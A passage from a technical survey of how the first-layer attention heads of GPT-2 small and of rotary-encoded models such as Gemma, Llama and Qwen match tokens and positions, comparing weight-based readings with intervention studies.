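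The low end of the table points to the same problem. Head 5 averages only 0.29, so it must generally rank the usual preceding tokens below average, perhaps because it gives common words low scores. The head matches tokens with themselves, and a token rarely precedes itself, but this can't be the main reason for the low average. A duplicate and its variants are a handful of keys out of 50,257, so putting them at the top hardly changes an average over the whole ranking.

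The case for head 7 is still good, because its high AUROC comes with specific matches, such as " sap" for "iens", that frequency wouldn't predict. The case for heads 11 and 6 is much weaker. They rank second and third in the table, but none of the example pairs that Kamoda and colleagues print comes from either head.

A frequent bigram also isn't always worth joining. "Of the" is one of the most common pairs in English, but a model gains little by treating it as a unit. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization has to be selective, since words that are already single tokens don't need it, and that their analysis doesn't explain how the model switches it off.

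### How position favours nearby tokens

Two of the six terms involve only positions and biases. In the plots for heads 1 and 7, $T^{p}$ rises steadily with the key's position $j$, apart from irregularities at the two ends. This favours nearby tokens even though $T^{p}$ does not depend on the query's position $i$, because the causal mask hides every token after $i$. The highest value still available is therefore always close to $i$.

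If the rise is a straight line with slope $g$, the effect is exactly a penalty on distance:

$$g\,j = g\,i - g\,(i - j).$$

The first part is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The rest lowers each score in proportion to the distance $i - j$, so attention falls off exponentially with distance. ALiBi is a positioning scheme that adds a penalty of this form to the scores by hand. GPT-2 learned a very similar one during training.

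The other term, $T^{pp}$, compares the two positions. For a query at position 500, it rises and falls in waves as the key's position changes, with high values near the query. Kamoda and colleagues connect this pattern with earlier work by Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, who found wave-like position embeddings in RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions.

The wave is still visible in the sum of the two terms, but it almost disappears after softmax, and the weight concentrates on the nearest tokens. Because softmax is exponential, a key that scores 40 below the best key receives $e^{-40/8}$, or about 0.7%, of that key's weight, so ripples among the distant keys have little effect.

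Kamoda and colleagues checked these predictions, which come from the weights alone, by running GPT-2 on OpenWebText and averaging the attention from position 500. Head 7 follows the predicted curve well, with most attention on the nearest tokens. In head 1, the position terms predict that a token attends mainly to itself, but the observed weights differ from that curve. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the difference to $T^{ee}$, which spans roughly −50 to 100 in this head, while $T^{pp}$ stays between about −40 and 0 across most positions. An earlier copy of the token gets nearly the same large token score as the token itself, so it can draw attention away from the current position.

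The check covers the shape of the position curve in averaged text, but not whether "iens" attends to " sap" when both are present. Testing that would require evaluating the token and position terms together on particular sentences.

### Which terms matter most

Kamoda and colleagues also measured how much each term affects attention. They subtracted one term from all the scores, applied softmax again, and compared the new weights $\alpha'$ with the original weights $\alpha$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

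$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha' \,\|\, \alpha) = \sum_j \alpha'_j \log\frac{\alpha'_j}{\alpha_j} .$$

The divergence is zero if removing the term doesn't change the attention weights. If a term accounts for the whole difference between weights of 0.88 and 0.12, removing it makes both weights 0.5, and the divergence is about 0.43.

By this measure, $T^{ee}$, $T^{e}$, $T^{p}$ and $T^{pp}$ contribute a good deal, while the mixed terms, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{ep}$, contribute less. Because the mixed terms are small, the effects of token and position can be described separately. If they were large, a head's preference for a token would change with position. The contributions don't add up to a total, however. Two terms that cancel each other would both look important when removed one at a time, even if removing them together changed nothing.

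The size of $T^{e}$ was unexpected, since it has no obvious role in detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues compared it with each token's frequency in OpenWebText and found a rank correlation of −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rarer tokens tend to get higher scores whatever the query. They treat frequency as a rough measure of how informative a token is, and on this reading head 7 tends to give informative tokens higher scores.

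That would help join fragments into words, because a fragment like " sap" is much rarer than "the" and would usually start with an advantage. But $T^{e}$ is the same for every query, so it can't be the missing switch, which has to depend on whether the current token needs to be joined to another.

### What layer normalization does at the first position

Layer normalization has at least two effects of its own in the first layer, although researchers often fold it into the adjacent weights or ignore it.

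Rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63). Normalizing the token embeddings by themselves evens out their lengths, reducing the variance from 0.19 to 0.00. The embeddings' directions still contain information about frequency, however, since $T^{e}$ tracks frequency even after normalization.

The second effect concerns the first position in the text. Its position embedding has exceptionally high variance, so $\sigma_j$ is large there, and dividing by it leaves scores closer to zero than dividing by an ordinary key's $\sigma_j$ would. If the scores are negative before division, the first position therefore ends up with a higher score. For example, if an ordinary key and the first key both have a hypothetical score of −4 before division, with $\sigma_j = 0.2$ for the ordinary key and 1 for the first, the scores become −20 and −4.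 After the division by 8, the first position gets $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as much attention as the other.

Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then rule that amplifies a key's attention weight if the key is in first position. They suggest that the rule makes the first token an attention sink, where a head can place attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Gurnee and others had found that in GPT-2 medium, the value vector of a text's first token is 19.4 times shorter than average, so attending to it moves very little information.

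This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it by changing the variance of the first position embedding and measuring the result. The effect also depends on the head and the length of the text. In a long text, the rise in $T^{p}$ lifts nearby tokens above the first one, and in the curves for position 500, the first token's advantage mostly disappears after softmax.

The last position, number 1,023 counting from zero, is unusual in the opposite way. Its embedding has very low variance, and when it is the query, its position scores are flat and near zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that it had too little training, because GPT-2 never has to predict a 1,025th token.

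### Attention as a product

Since softmax exponentiates the scores, terms that add in the score multiply in the attention weight. Gibson uses this to write the attention from position $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{\pi_j\, f(t_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \pi_{j'}\, f(t_{j'})} .$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the positional kernel, the share of attention that position $j$ would receive if every token were identical. The content factor $f(t_j)$ raises or lowers that share depending on the token at that position. A position with a kernel value of 0.02 and a content factor of 3 gets the same attention as one with a kernel value of 0.06 and a content factor of 1.

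Of the six terms, the kernel combines $T^{pp}$, $T^{ep}$ and $T^{p}$, and the content factor combines $T^{ee}$, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{e}$. Both depend on the querying token and its position, so Gibson mostly fixes the query as " the". The kernels change little with the querying token, which agrees with the small contribution of $T^{ep}$ that Kamoda and colleagues measured.

The obstacle is again $\sigma_j$, which ties token and position together in every key. Gibson replaces the exact key with a sum of two parts. With centred embeddings, and with $\gamma$ merged into $W_K$, it is

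$$k_j \approx \sqrt{768}\left(\frac{W_K(e_j + p_i)}{\lVert e_j + p_i\rVert} + \frac{W_K(p_j - p_i)}{\sqrt{\lVert p_j\rVert^2 + C^2}}\right).$$

The first part treats the token as if it were at the query's position $i$, so it depends on $j$ only through which token is there. The second part corrects for the token's actual position, using a typical token length $C$ of about 3.5 instead of the true length. At $j = i$ the correction is zero and the formula is exact. The correction is small for nearby keys, so using $C$ adds little error there, and most first-layer heads put most of their attention within the previous 50 tokens.

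The approximation relies on token and position embeddings being nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and on the length of $p_j$ changing slowly. The normalization is not constant, since the length of the summed vector at a given position varies by about 20% either way depending on the token. Gibson tested the result on 100 texts from OpenWebText. For the six heads used in the rest of the work, the approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

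### Four groups of heads

Gibson finds three kernel shapes in the first layer: local, slowly decaying and nearly uniform. Together with the content factors, these shapes suggest the following groups.

| Heads | Where they attend | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | mainly the previous 5 tokens | detokenization |
| 1, 5 | copies of the current token | finding duplicates |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | a decaying average over about 50 tokens | summarizing recent text |
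| 11 | nearly everywhere equally | unclear |

The boundaries between types of head are rough. For example, the forum post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* counts head 10 as a third duplicate-token head but estimates that only about 25% of its attention goes to that task.

The same post shows that heads that match a token with itself attend to earlier copies as well as the current position, a point Molina's token lists left open. Head 5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies, including the current one, with only a slight decline over distance. If a token at position 500 has one earlier copy, at position 200, each gets about half the attention. Head 1 favours nearby copies, and its attention falls off exponentially with distance. Head 5 also treats a few very common tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and " and", as if they belonged together.

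A head's output can carry information about position even when its scores depend mainly on the token. Head 5, for example, copies the position embeddings of the matching tokens along with the rest of their content. The post traces this effect to the first feed-forward block, where the input to neuron 1168 rises by about 1.0 when the matching tokens are on average 100 tokens back.

### Six heads as a bag of tokens

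For the six averaging heads, Gibson goes further and replaces attention with a fixed weighted sum. The difficulty is the denominator of the product formula, which depends on every token in the text. Suppose, as a simplification, that the tokens are independent draws from one distribution. Then the variance of the denominator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\sum_j \pi_j^2 ,$$

and the sum is small when the kernel is broad. For a kernel that decays exponentially over 50 tokens it is about 0.01, so the denominator varies only a tenth as much as a single content factor. For a kernel spread evenly over 5 tokens it is 0.2, and the denominator varies nearly half as much. Treating the denominator as a constant is therefore reasonable for the averaging heads and unreasonable for the detokenization heads.

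Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson measured the denominators for the query " the" in 1,000 texts. The denominators cluster around a common value in each head. They vary most in heads 0, 6 and 8 because those heads' content factors depend on stop words (very common words like "the"), and texts differ in how many stop words they contain. Computer code is an outlier for heads 6 and 8.

With constant denominators, the procedure runs as follows:

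1. Fix the query as " the" at position 512, and take the six denominators from one ordinary "calibration text".
2. Replace the six kernels, which are much alike, with a single median kernel.
3. Calculate from the weights how much each vocabulary token, passed through the six heads, would raise or lower the input of each of the 3,072 neurons in the first feed-forward block.
4. Keep the neurons that respond strongly to at least 20 tokens.

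The effect of the surrounding text on a neuron is then a sum of fixed contributions, one per token, that fade with distance. Word order matters only through this fading, so a second forum post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, calls the summary a bag of words.

More than 100 neurons pass the filter, and many have recognizable subjects. Neuron 704 gets positive contributions from "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" and negative ones from "favor", "mom" and "Texas", so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It did not activate on the calibration text, so this finding comes from the weights. The published lists are tidier than the raw ones because Gibson had a language model label the neurons and told it to leave out any neurons dominated by glitch tokens, which are strings that hardly look like words.

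To test the approximation, Gibson placed " the" at each position in turn and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. A correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% unexplained after the best straight-line correction, which suggests that the predictions are sometimes also off in scale or level, although the two medians need not come from the same neuron. For example, the method consistently underestimates the contribution to a neuron that responds to religious texts, because the Bible has an unusual density of stop words.

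This result is good for finding out what a neuron responds to, but less good for predicting its exact input. It also covers only one querying token, " the", which both the method and the test used. For that token, the query-key comparison in these six heads mostly sets a window over the recent text and adjusts it for the kind of word, rather than picking out particular tokens.

### Where the two methods apply

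Both methods require the position signal to be separable from the token. GPT-2's learned position embeddings meet this condition in the first layer. Gibson notes that position is even easier to separate in ALiBi and the similar scheme in T5, because they add a position bias directly to the attention score and normalization never mixes it with the token. Rotary encoding is harder because the query-key comparison itself changes with distance.

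The self-assertion terms, $T^{e}$ and $T^{p}$, also require $u$ to be nonzero. The query bias and the query-side $\beta$ each produce terms of this kind, so removing both eliminates them. A model without either must get any preference for nearby or informative tokens from its comparison terms or its positioning scheme. Because $T^{e}$ and $T^{p}$ contribute so much in GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues question whether models can do without biases.

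The methods differ in how much they need besides the weights. Kamoda and colleagues can compute every term exactly from the weights for a given pair of tokens and positions. A curve for position alone still depends on the token through $\sigma_j$, so they plot $T^{pp}$ for the average, largest and smallest values of $\sigma_j$ across the vocabulary. Gibson's kernels and content factors also come from the weights, but the bag-of-tokens summary needs denominators from a real text. In *Positional kernels of attention heads*, Gibson therefore concedes that a purely weight-based analysis is not possible here, and suggests calibrating on code when studying code.

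## Whether different readings of the same heads agree

Three readings cover all twelve first-layer heads of GPT-2 small. Molina's vocabulary probe lists the keys each head scores highest, the bigram test by Kamoda and colleagues measures how well each head's token scores pick out common preceding tokens, and Gibson groups the heads largely by how far back they attend. All three depend mainly on the weights. Interventions, in which researchers change a head's output and measure the effect on the model's predictions, provide another kind of evidence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this for a task about names, and *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) does it for a task about years.

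| Head | Top key for "time", "life", "world" | Bigram AUROC | Gibson's group | Role found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level, battery, legraph | 0.73 | averaging | – |
| 1 | time, Life, World | 0.40 | duplicate-token | duplicate-token head (names); carries the start year (years) |
| 2 | cinematic, Notre, 1914 | 0.55 | averaging | – |
| 3 | space, augh, under | 0.63 | detokenization | carries the start year (years) |
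| 4 | soft, Middle, ether | 0.69 | detokenization | – |
| 5 | time, life, world | 0.29 | duplicate-token | carries the start year (years) |
| 6 | Rated, Fukushima, ipt | 0.79 | averaging | – |
| 7 | Show, pro, Disc | 0.88 | detokenization | – |
| 8 | java, shark, edit | 0.44 | averaging | – |
| 9 | stones, Trojan, Rogers | 0.40 | averaging | – |
| 10 | time, life, world | 0.62 | averaging | "fuzzy" duplicate-token head (names) |
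| 11 | Wine, PHI, agus | 0.81 | unclear | – |

A dash means that neither study singled out the head.

The weight readings agree best on heads 1, 5 and 7. Heads 1 and 5 look like duplicate-token heads in both Molina's lists and Gibson's groups. Head 7 has the highest AUROC, keys that complete words, and a short attention window.

The agreement is looser across the whole table. Gibson's three detokenization heads rank first, fifth and sixth by AUROC. Of the 220 ways to pick three heads out of twelve, 23 have a rank sum at least as low, so a random choice would do this well about one time in ten.

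### What the bigram score leaves out

The AUROC uses only the token term, so a head can score well even if it rarely attends to the preceding token. The preference a head needs depends on how much attention the preceding position gets to begin with. Suppose that this share is $\pi$ when all tokens are alike, and that the preceding token has a content factor of $f$ while every other token has a factor of 1. Its attention weight is then

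$$\frac{\pi f}{\pi f + 1 - \pi},$$

which reaches one half when $f = (1-\pi)/\pi$. Since softmax works on scores divided by 8, this takes a score advantage of $8 \ln f$.

| Attention spread evenly over | $\pi$ | $f$ needed | Score advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.2 | 4 | 11 |
| 50 tokens | 0.02 | 49 | 31 |
| 500 tokens | 0.002 | 499 | 50 |

The three rows roughly describe the detokenization heads, the averaging heads and head 11 in a long text. In head 7, the token term runs from −35 to 31, so an advantage of 11 is easy to reach, while one of 50 would take up most of the range. Head 11 attends almost evenly to the whole text, so even with a very strong preference for " sap", it would give nearly the same attention to the " sap" just before "iens" as to one two paragraphs earlier. Its AUROC of 0.81 is therefore poor evidence of detokenization, and nobody seems to know what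 the head does instead.

Head 6 has the same problem to a lesser degree. A preference for common preceding tokens is partly a preference for related words, as with "North" and "Korea", which could help a head summarize the last 50 tokens. But this is a guess, and the head's top keys don't support it.

The vocabulary lists and the AUROC also describe different parts of the same ranking. Molina prints only the top three of 50,257 keys, whereas the AUROC averages over the whole ranking and gives frequent pairs more weight. A few odd tokens can fill the top of head 6's list while the usual preceding tokens still rank well above average. The reverse may be true of head 3. Its keys "space", "lunch" and "under" form real compounds with "time" and "world", but such pairs are rare compared with "the time" or "the world", so they add little to its score of 0.63. Gibson places head 3 with the detokenization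 heads largely because of its short window, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

Head 4's keys for the three nouns suggest no clear relation, but in the examples from Kamoda and colleagues, it ranks the correct first piece of the word highest for "iens" and "tarian". Common nouns are already single tokens, so they are a poor test of a head that joins word fragments.

### Duplicate-token heads in the name circuit

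Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference between the two names' logits (the model's raw output scores) is 3.56. The researchers looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching:

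1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original again with one head's output taken from the other version and all other heads frozen. Record what a chosen later component would now receive.
3. Run the original once more, give that component the recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

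The result is a circuit of 26 heads. Near the end of the model, "name mover" heads copy a name into the prediction. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from "John". To find where the S-inhibition heads get the information about which name to avoid, Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the S-inhibition heads' value vectors. Four heads had a clear effect. Two are the duplicate-token heads, head 1 of the first layer and head 0 of layer 3, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads. Patching the path to the S-inhibition heads' keys instead identified head 10 of the first layer, which Wang and colleagues call a fuzzy duplicate-token head because it also attends to the first "John" but spreads much of its attention over other tokens.

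Knockouts roughly show how much each duplicate-token head contributes. The circuit alone has a logit difference of about 3.1, which fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages. With only head 1 working it was 1.90, with only head 10 it was 1.66, and with only the layer-3 head it was 1.05, so the fuzzy head matters almost as much as head 1. The heads outside the circuit, including head 5, were switched off in these tests, so in the full model other heads might make up for some of the loss.

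Head 10 also shows how a test can miss a head. Wang and colleagues fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured how strongly each head attended from each token to its earlier copy. Head 1 and the layer-3 head ranked among the top three heads in the whole model, but head 10 did not stand out. Every copy in this test is 100 tokens back, and head 10 attends to copies only at short range. In the example sentence, the two Johns are six tokens apart.

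Head 5 matches tokens with themselves at least as clearly as head 10 does, yet it is not in the circuit, perhaps because of the kind of information the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues found that altering only the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that head 1 seems to encode the relative position of nearby copies more precisely than head 5 does. Head 5's effect on neuron 1168 grows roughly in proportion to distance, so the increase of about 1.0 at 100 tokens would be about 0.06 at six.

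Wang and colleagues did not have time to check whether the QK matrix matches token embeddings with themselves. Molina's lists and the bright diagonal found by Kamoda and colleagues have since provided this check for head 1. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) adds support for another part of the circuit. Its method splits weight matrices into components without using circuit labels and finds a duplicate-name component in the layer-3 head that feeds an S-inhibition head.

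Later papers do not always repeat the original labels. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) lists head 1 as a previous-token head in this circuit. Wang and colleagues gave that role to heads in layers 2 and 4, which had the highest previous-token scores on random text, and their evidence favours the original label.

A head can also have several unrelated roles, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do. Gibson's "averaging" label for head 10 and Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy duplicate-token" label may therefore both be right.

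### The missing test of heads 3, 4 and 7

We can learn little about detokenization from either intervention study. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens, so there were few word fragments for a head to join.

The year task looks more promising, because GPT-2 splits a year such as 1732 into "17" and "32". Hanna and colleagues gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and used path patching to look for the heads that help it predict an ending above 32. They replaced the start year's last two digits with "01" and found that first-layer heads 1, 3 and 5 supply information at the position of those digits, which later heads pass on.

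This is the only intervention I would count for head 3 or head 5, and it doesn't test either head's label.

The token "32" usually has no earlier copy in the sentence, so heads 1 and 5 attend to the token itself and act much like a second token embedding, as the forum post puts it. The replacement sentence has the same "17" before the changed digits, so whatever head 3 copies from the "17" is also unchanged, and the patch can't show whether head 3 joins the two pieces.

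Heads 4 and 7 did not stand out in either study, and there seems to be no published ablation of heads 3, 4 and 7 on split words. In the closest experiment, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested a whole attention layer in a larger model, using artificially split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Copying the layer-1 attention output at the last piece from one word's run into the other's closed 50.8% of the gap between their later representations. For pairs of whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6.2%. Layer-1 attention therefore affects later representations much more when there are pieces of a word to join, but the result doesn't show which heads are responsible. Copying only the outputs of heads 3, 4 and 7 between "sapiens" and "Aliens" in GPT-2 small would test Gibson's label directly.

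### Four first-layer heads in a smaller model

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, carried out a more complete series of tests on a different model, with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads. Xu trained it on short stories mixed with prompts that state a secret code word and later ask for it. For each head, Xu collected the outputs at the point of the question over 2,000 prompts and calculated the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix. The participation ratio is

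$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

which is roughly the number of directions that the outputs span. A head whose output is the same for every prompt has a ratio near 1. In four first-layer heads, the ratio rose from about 2 to more than 20 while the model was learning the task.

These heads attended to the code word's earlier position 42 to 95 times as much as to an average other position, compared with 2 to 18 times for the remaining first-layer heads. Xu then ablated the four heads by setting their outputs to zero, and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 15.1%. Ablating four other first-layer heads left accuracy at 84.7%. The most damaging single-head ablation lowered accuracy only to 59.6%, so the larger drop depends on more than one head.

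The study gives less evidence about what the queries and keys match, because the spectral signal comes from the heads' outputs. Xu compares the four heads to induction heads, but an induction head relies on an earlier layer to prepare its keys, and there is no layer before the first. The code words come from a fixed list of 512 tokens, so the heads may simply have learned to score those tokens highly.

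Xu also trained the model from five other random seeds, and in those models the signal picked out heads in layers 5 to 7 instead. In one of them, however, ablating the original four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%, slightly more than ablating the heads the signal had picked. Either the signal missed some important heads, or removing any four first-layer heads would have done similar damage. The random control for that model covered only layers 6 and 7, so it can't rule out either explanation.

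### How independent the readings are

Molina's lists and the diagonal that Kamoda and colleagues found come from nearly the same calculation, apart from how they handle normalization. Their agreement on head 1 is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence. Gibson's content factors include the same token term, but the groups also draw on the position embeddings, and the AUROC uses word counts from outside the model. Head 7 therefore has some partly independent support, since its preferred pairs match real text and its window is short enough for it to use them.

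The interventions are more independent because they and the weight readings can go wrong in different ways. A weight reading can mislead by scoring pairs that never compete for attention in real text. Path patching can miss a head if the replacement sentence leaves the relevant information unchanged. For example, according to the forum post on duplicate-token neurons, an ablation that keeps the current position fixed would hide the position information that most first-layer heads supply. The two kinds of evidence still overlap somewhat, since Wang and colleagues named the heads that patching had found by using attention patterns, which come from the same queries and keys.

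Head 1 has the best-supported label, because its weights, its attention on random tokens and interventions all indicate duplicate matching. Weights and observed attention also support head 5's label, but no intervention tests its role with repeated tokens. No intervention supports head 7's label.

Labels can also vary within a single method. In a GPT-2-style model of the same size that others had trained on different data, Xu classified heads by where they attend from one position, then repeated this at five positions. Only 11 of 14 heads that attend to the current position and 7 of 9 previous-token heads kept their label throughout. All the readings in the twelve-head table also come from the same training run. If GPT-2 small behaves like Xu's small models, retraining it from another seed could put the same functions in different heads.

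## Position in later layers and in models with rotary encoding

Kamoda and colleagues could separate token from position because GPT-2 adds a known position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Most newer models add no position vector to the embedding. They use rotary position encoding, which introduces position into the query-key comparison by rotating the queries and keys. The later layers of any transformer, including GPT-2, present a different difficulty because earlier layers have already mixed position with everything else in the residual stream.

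### A separate QK matrix for every distance

Rotary encoding groups the entries of a query into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It does the same with the key. At position $i$, the point in plane $m$ turns by an angle of $i\,g_m$, where the speeds usually follow

$$g_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d}, \qquad m = 1, \dots, d/2,$$

and $d$ is the head dimension. The fastest plane turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Llama 3 uses 500,000 in place of 10,000, which makes the slow planes slower still.

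Let $R_n$ be the matrix that turns every plane by $n$ steps. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = (R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j = x_i^\top \big(W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\big)\, x_j .$$

When the rotated query and key are multiplied, their rotations combine into a single rotation $R$ that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The QK matrix is replaced by $W_Q^\top R W_K$, which changes with distance, so any analysis of the weights has to specify the distance it describes. Leaving out $R$ gives the matrix for distance 0, but the only token at that distance is the querying token itself. A table built from $W_Q^\top W_K$ would thus score "wild" for "life" at a distance that two different tokens can't have.

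How much the distance matters depends on the plane. Suppose the query and key have length 1 in some plane and point the same way before rotation. Their contribution to the score is the cosine of the angle between them afterwards:

| Distance in tokens | At 1 radian per token | At 0.001 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
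| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

In the fast plane, a perfect match becomes almost a perfect mismatch three tokens away. At six tokens the plane has nearly completed a full turn and the match returns, so one fast plane isn't enough to identify a distance. That requires several planes with different speeds, which all line up at only one distance.

With rotary encoding, the key bias can also affect attention in models that have one, such as Qwen2.5. In GPT-2, the term $x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$ is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. Rotation changes this term to $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$, which varies with $j$.

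The first layer of a rotary model is in one respect easier to interpret than GPT-2's. Its input is the normalized token embedding alone, with no position vector to alter the normalization, and an attention score depends only on two tokens and the distance between them. However, each distance needs its own table of token-pair scores, so a context of 8,000 tokens requires 8,000 tables for each head.

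### Fast planes for position, slow planes for content

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) examines how Google's Gemma 7B uses the 128 planes in each head. The researchers ran the model on ten quotations from Shakespeare and measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane. A plane can't add more to a score than the product of the two lengths. Planes with short vectors therefore contribute little, but long vectors don't guarantee a large contribution, because the query and key may be at right angles.

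The slowest planes had the longest vectors in every layer. Fast planes stood out mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, they stood out in only two of the 16 heads, head 5 and head 8. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, apparently regardless of what the tokens are.

A simple construction would produce such heads. If every query and key in a head equals the same vector $\psi$, the score at distance $n$ is

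$$\sum_m \lVert \psi^{(m)} \rVert^2 \cos(n\, g_m),$$

where $\psi^{(m)}$ is the part of $\psi$ in plane $m$. The sum is largest at $n = 0$, and it drops off quickly if $\psi$ lies mostly in the fast planes. Turning all the keys one step forward moves the peak to the previous token.

To check whether Gemma does this, Barbero and colleagues compared actual scores with the maximum possible for the lengths of the queries and keys. In head 5, six successive tokens' scores with themselves were 70% to 81% of the maximum. In head 8, scores for the previous token were only 18% to 45% of the maximum, so the construction fits that head loosely. The previous token still scored more than 10 points higher than the current one every time, which is decisive after softmax.

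A head with no position information can't do this by itself. If the same token appears twice in a row, both copies have the same key, so neither can get more than half of the attention.

The evidence that slow planes are used for content is less direct. For example, one head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Fast planes detect the apostrophe. A single slow plane, turning at about 0.0002 radians per token, contributes about +24.9 to the unscaled score for the opening marker and −85.5 for ordinary tokens. The model divides scores by 16, the square root of the head dimension, so 24.9 becomes about 1.6, which is most of the head's total score of about 2 for the marker.

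Barbero and colleagues also trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, leaving the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated. If those planes carry content, losing their rotation should do no harm. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 with full rotation to 4.441 on Wikipedia and stayed at about 6.44 on a set of instructions. This is consistent with the slow planes carrying content, but it is only weak evidence, because leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead also slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia, to 4.459, although it did a little worse on the instructions. Unrotated planes are easier to read from the weights because they match content in the same way at any distance, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so a single table covers them.

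Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested whether each head in a small Gemma 2 model attends by position or by content. Their prompt pairs 256 names with colours and asks for one person's colour. They swapped blocks of the prompt and compared the attention before and after. They counted a head as positional if its attention stayed in the same places and as symbolic if it moved with the text. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in late layers were more symbolic.

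Urrutia and colleagues then repeated the test on each plane separately. Slow planes followed content and moderately fast planes followed position, much as in Gemma 7B. In the fastest planes, some heads scored high for both, which the team proves can happen only when attention is nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with the positional heads that Barbero and colleagues found, which rely on the fastest planes. A likely explanation is that most other heads have very short vectors in those planes, so the planes produce almost flat scores on their own. Both studies measured models as they processed text, and neither shows which tokens the weights would match.

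### First-layer weights in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Few published studies read the weights of the first layers of rotary models. The closest to the GPT-2 readings is *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It looked for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed distance, from 0 to 4 tokens back. Most of these heads kept at least half of that attention when the input was random tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaningful text.

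The queries and keys in these heads hardly vary from token to token. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the singular values $\sigma_\ell$ of the matrix that holds all the queries, or all the keys:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell^2} .$$

The ratio is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line. In each model, it averaged above 0.9 for either the queries or the keys of the fixed-distance heads.

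To find out why, Cheng and colleagues passed the embedding of every token in the vocabulary through the first layer's query and key matrices. In Gemma, and less strongly in Llama, the embeddings lie close to a cone, so each token has nearly the same component along a shared axis. The matrices of these heads amplify that axis more than the differences between tokens. For Qwen, they conclude that large query and key biases outweigh the token embeddings. But their text also describes the embeddings' contribution as much larger than the biases, which would undercut this explanation.

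When both queries and keys are nearly constant, the score is a sum of waves in the distance,

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_m A_m \cos\big(g_m (i-j) + \varphi_m\big),$$

with strengths $A_m$ and offsets $\varphi_m$ that are almost the same for all tokens. Such a head encodes no token relation to speak of. Cheng and colleagues also switched off the rotation in a few planes at a time. The attention at the fixed distance fell most when they chose fast planes and least when they chose slow ones, which agrees with the findings in Gemma 7B.

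They infer that rotation alone creates the pattern, but their measurements show only that the queries or the keys are nearly constant. If the keys still vary, the head can attend more to some tokens than to others, and if the queries vary, the distance at which it attends most can change with the querying token.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses the question of content more directly. It breaks the weights of a model with rotary encoding into small components and calculates how strongly each query component matches each key component at each distance. In attention layer 1, some pairs match about equally well at every distance, so their effect depends only on whether the text contains something that activates them. The calculation uses only the weights and one statistic from data, the usual sign of each component's activation.

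Cheng and colleagues selected heads that attend at a fixed distance, so their results don't apply to heads that match tokens. No one seems to have computed an equivalent of Molina's vocabulary lists or the bigram test at each distance for Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Pythia. Nobody can yet say from the weights whether these models have a first-layer head like GPT-2's head 7.

### How absolute position gets back in

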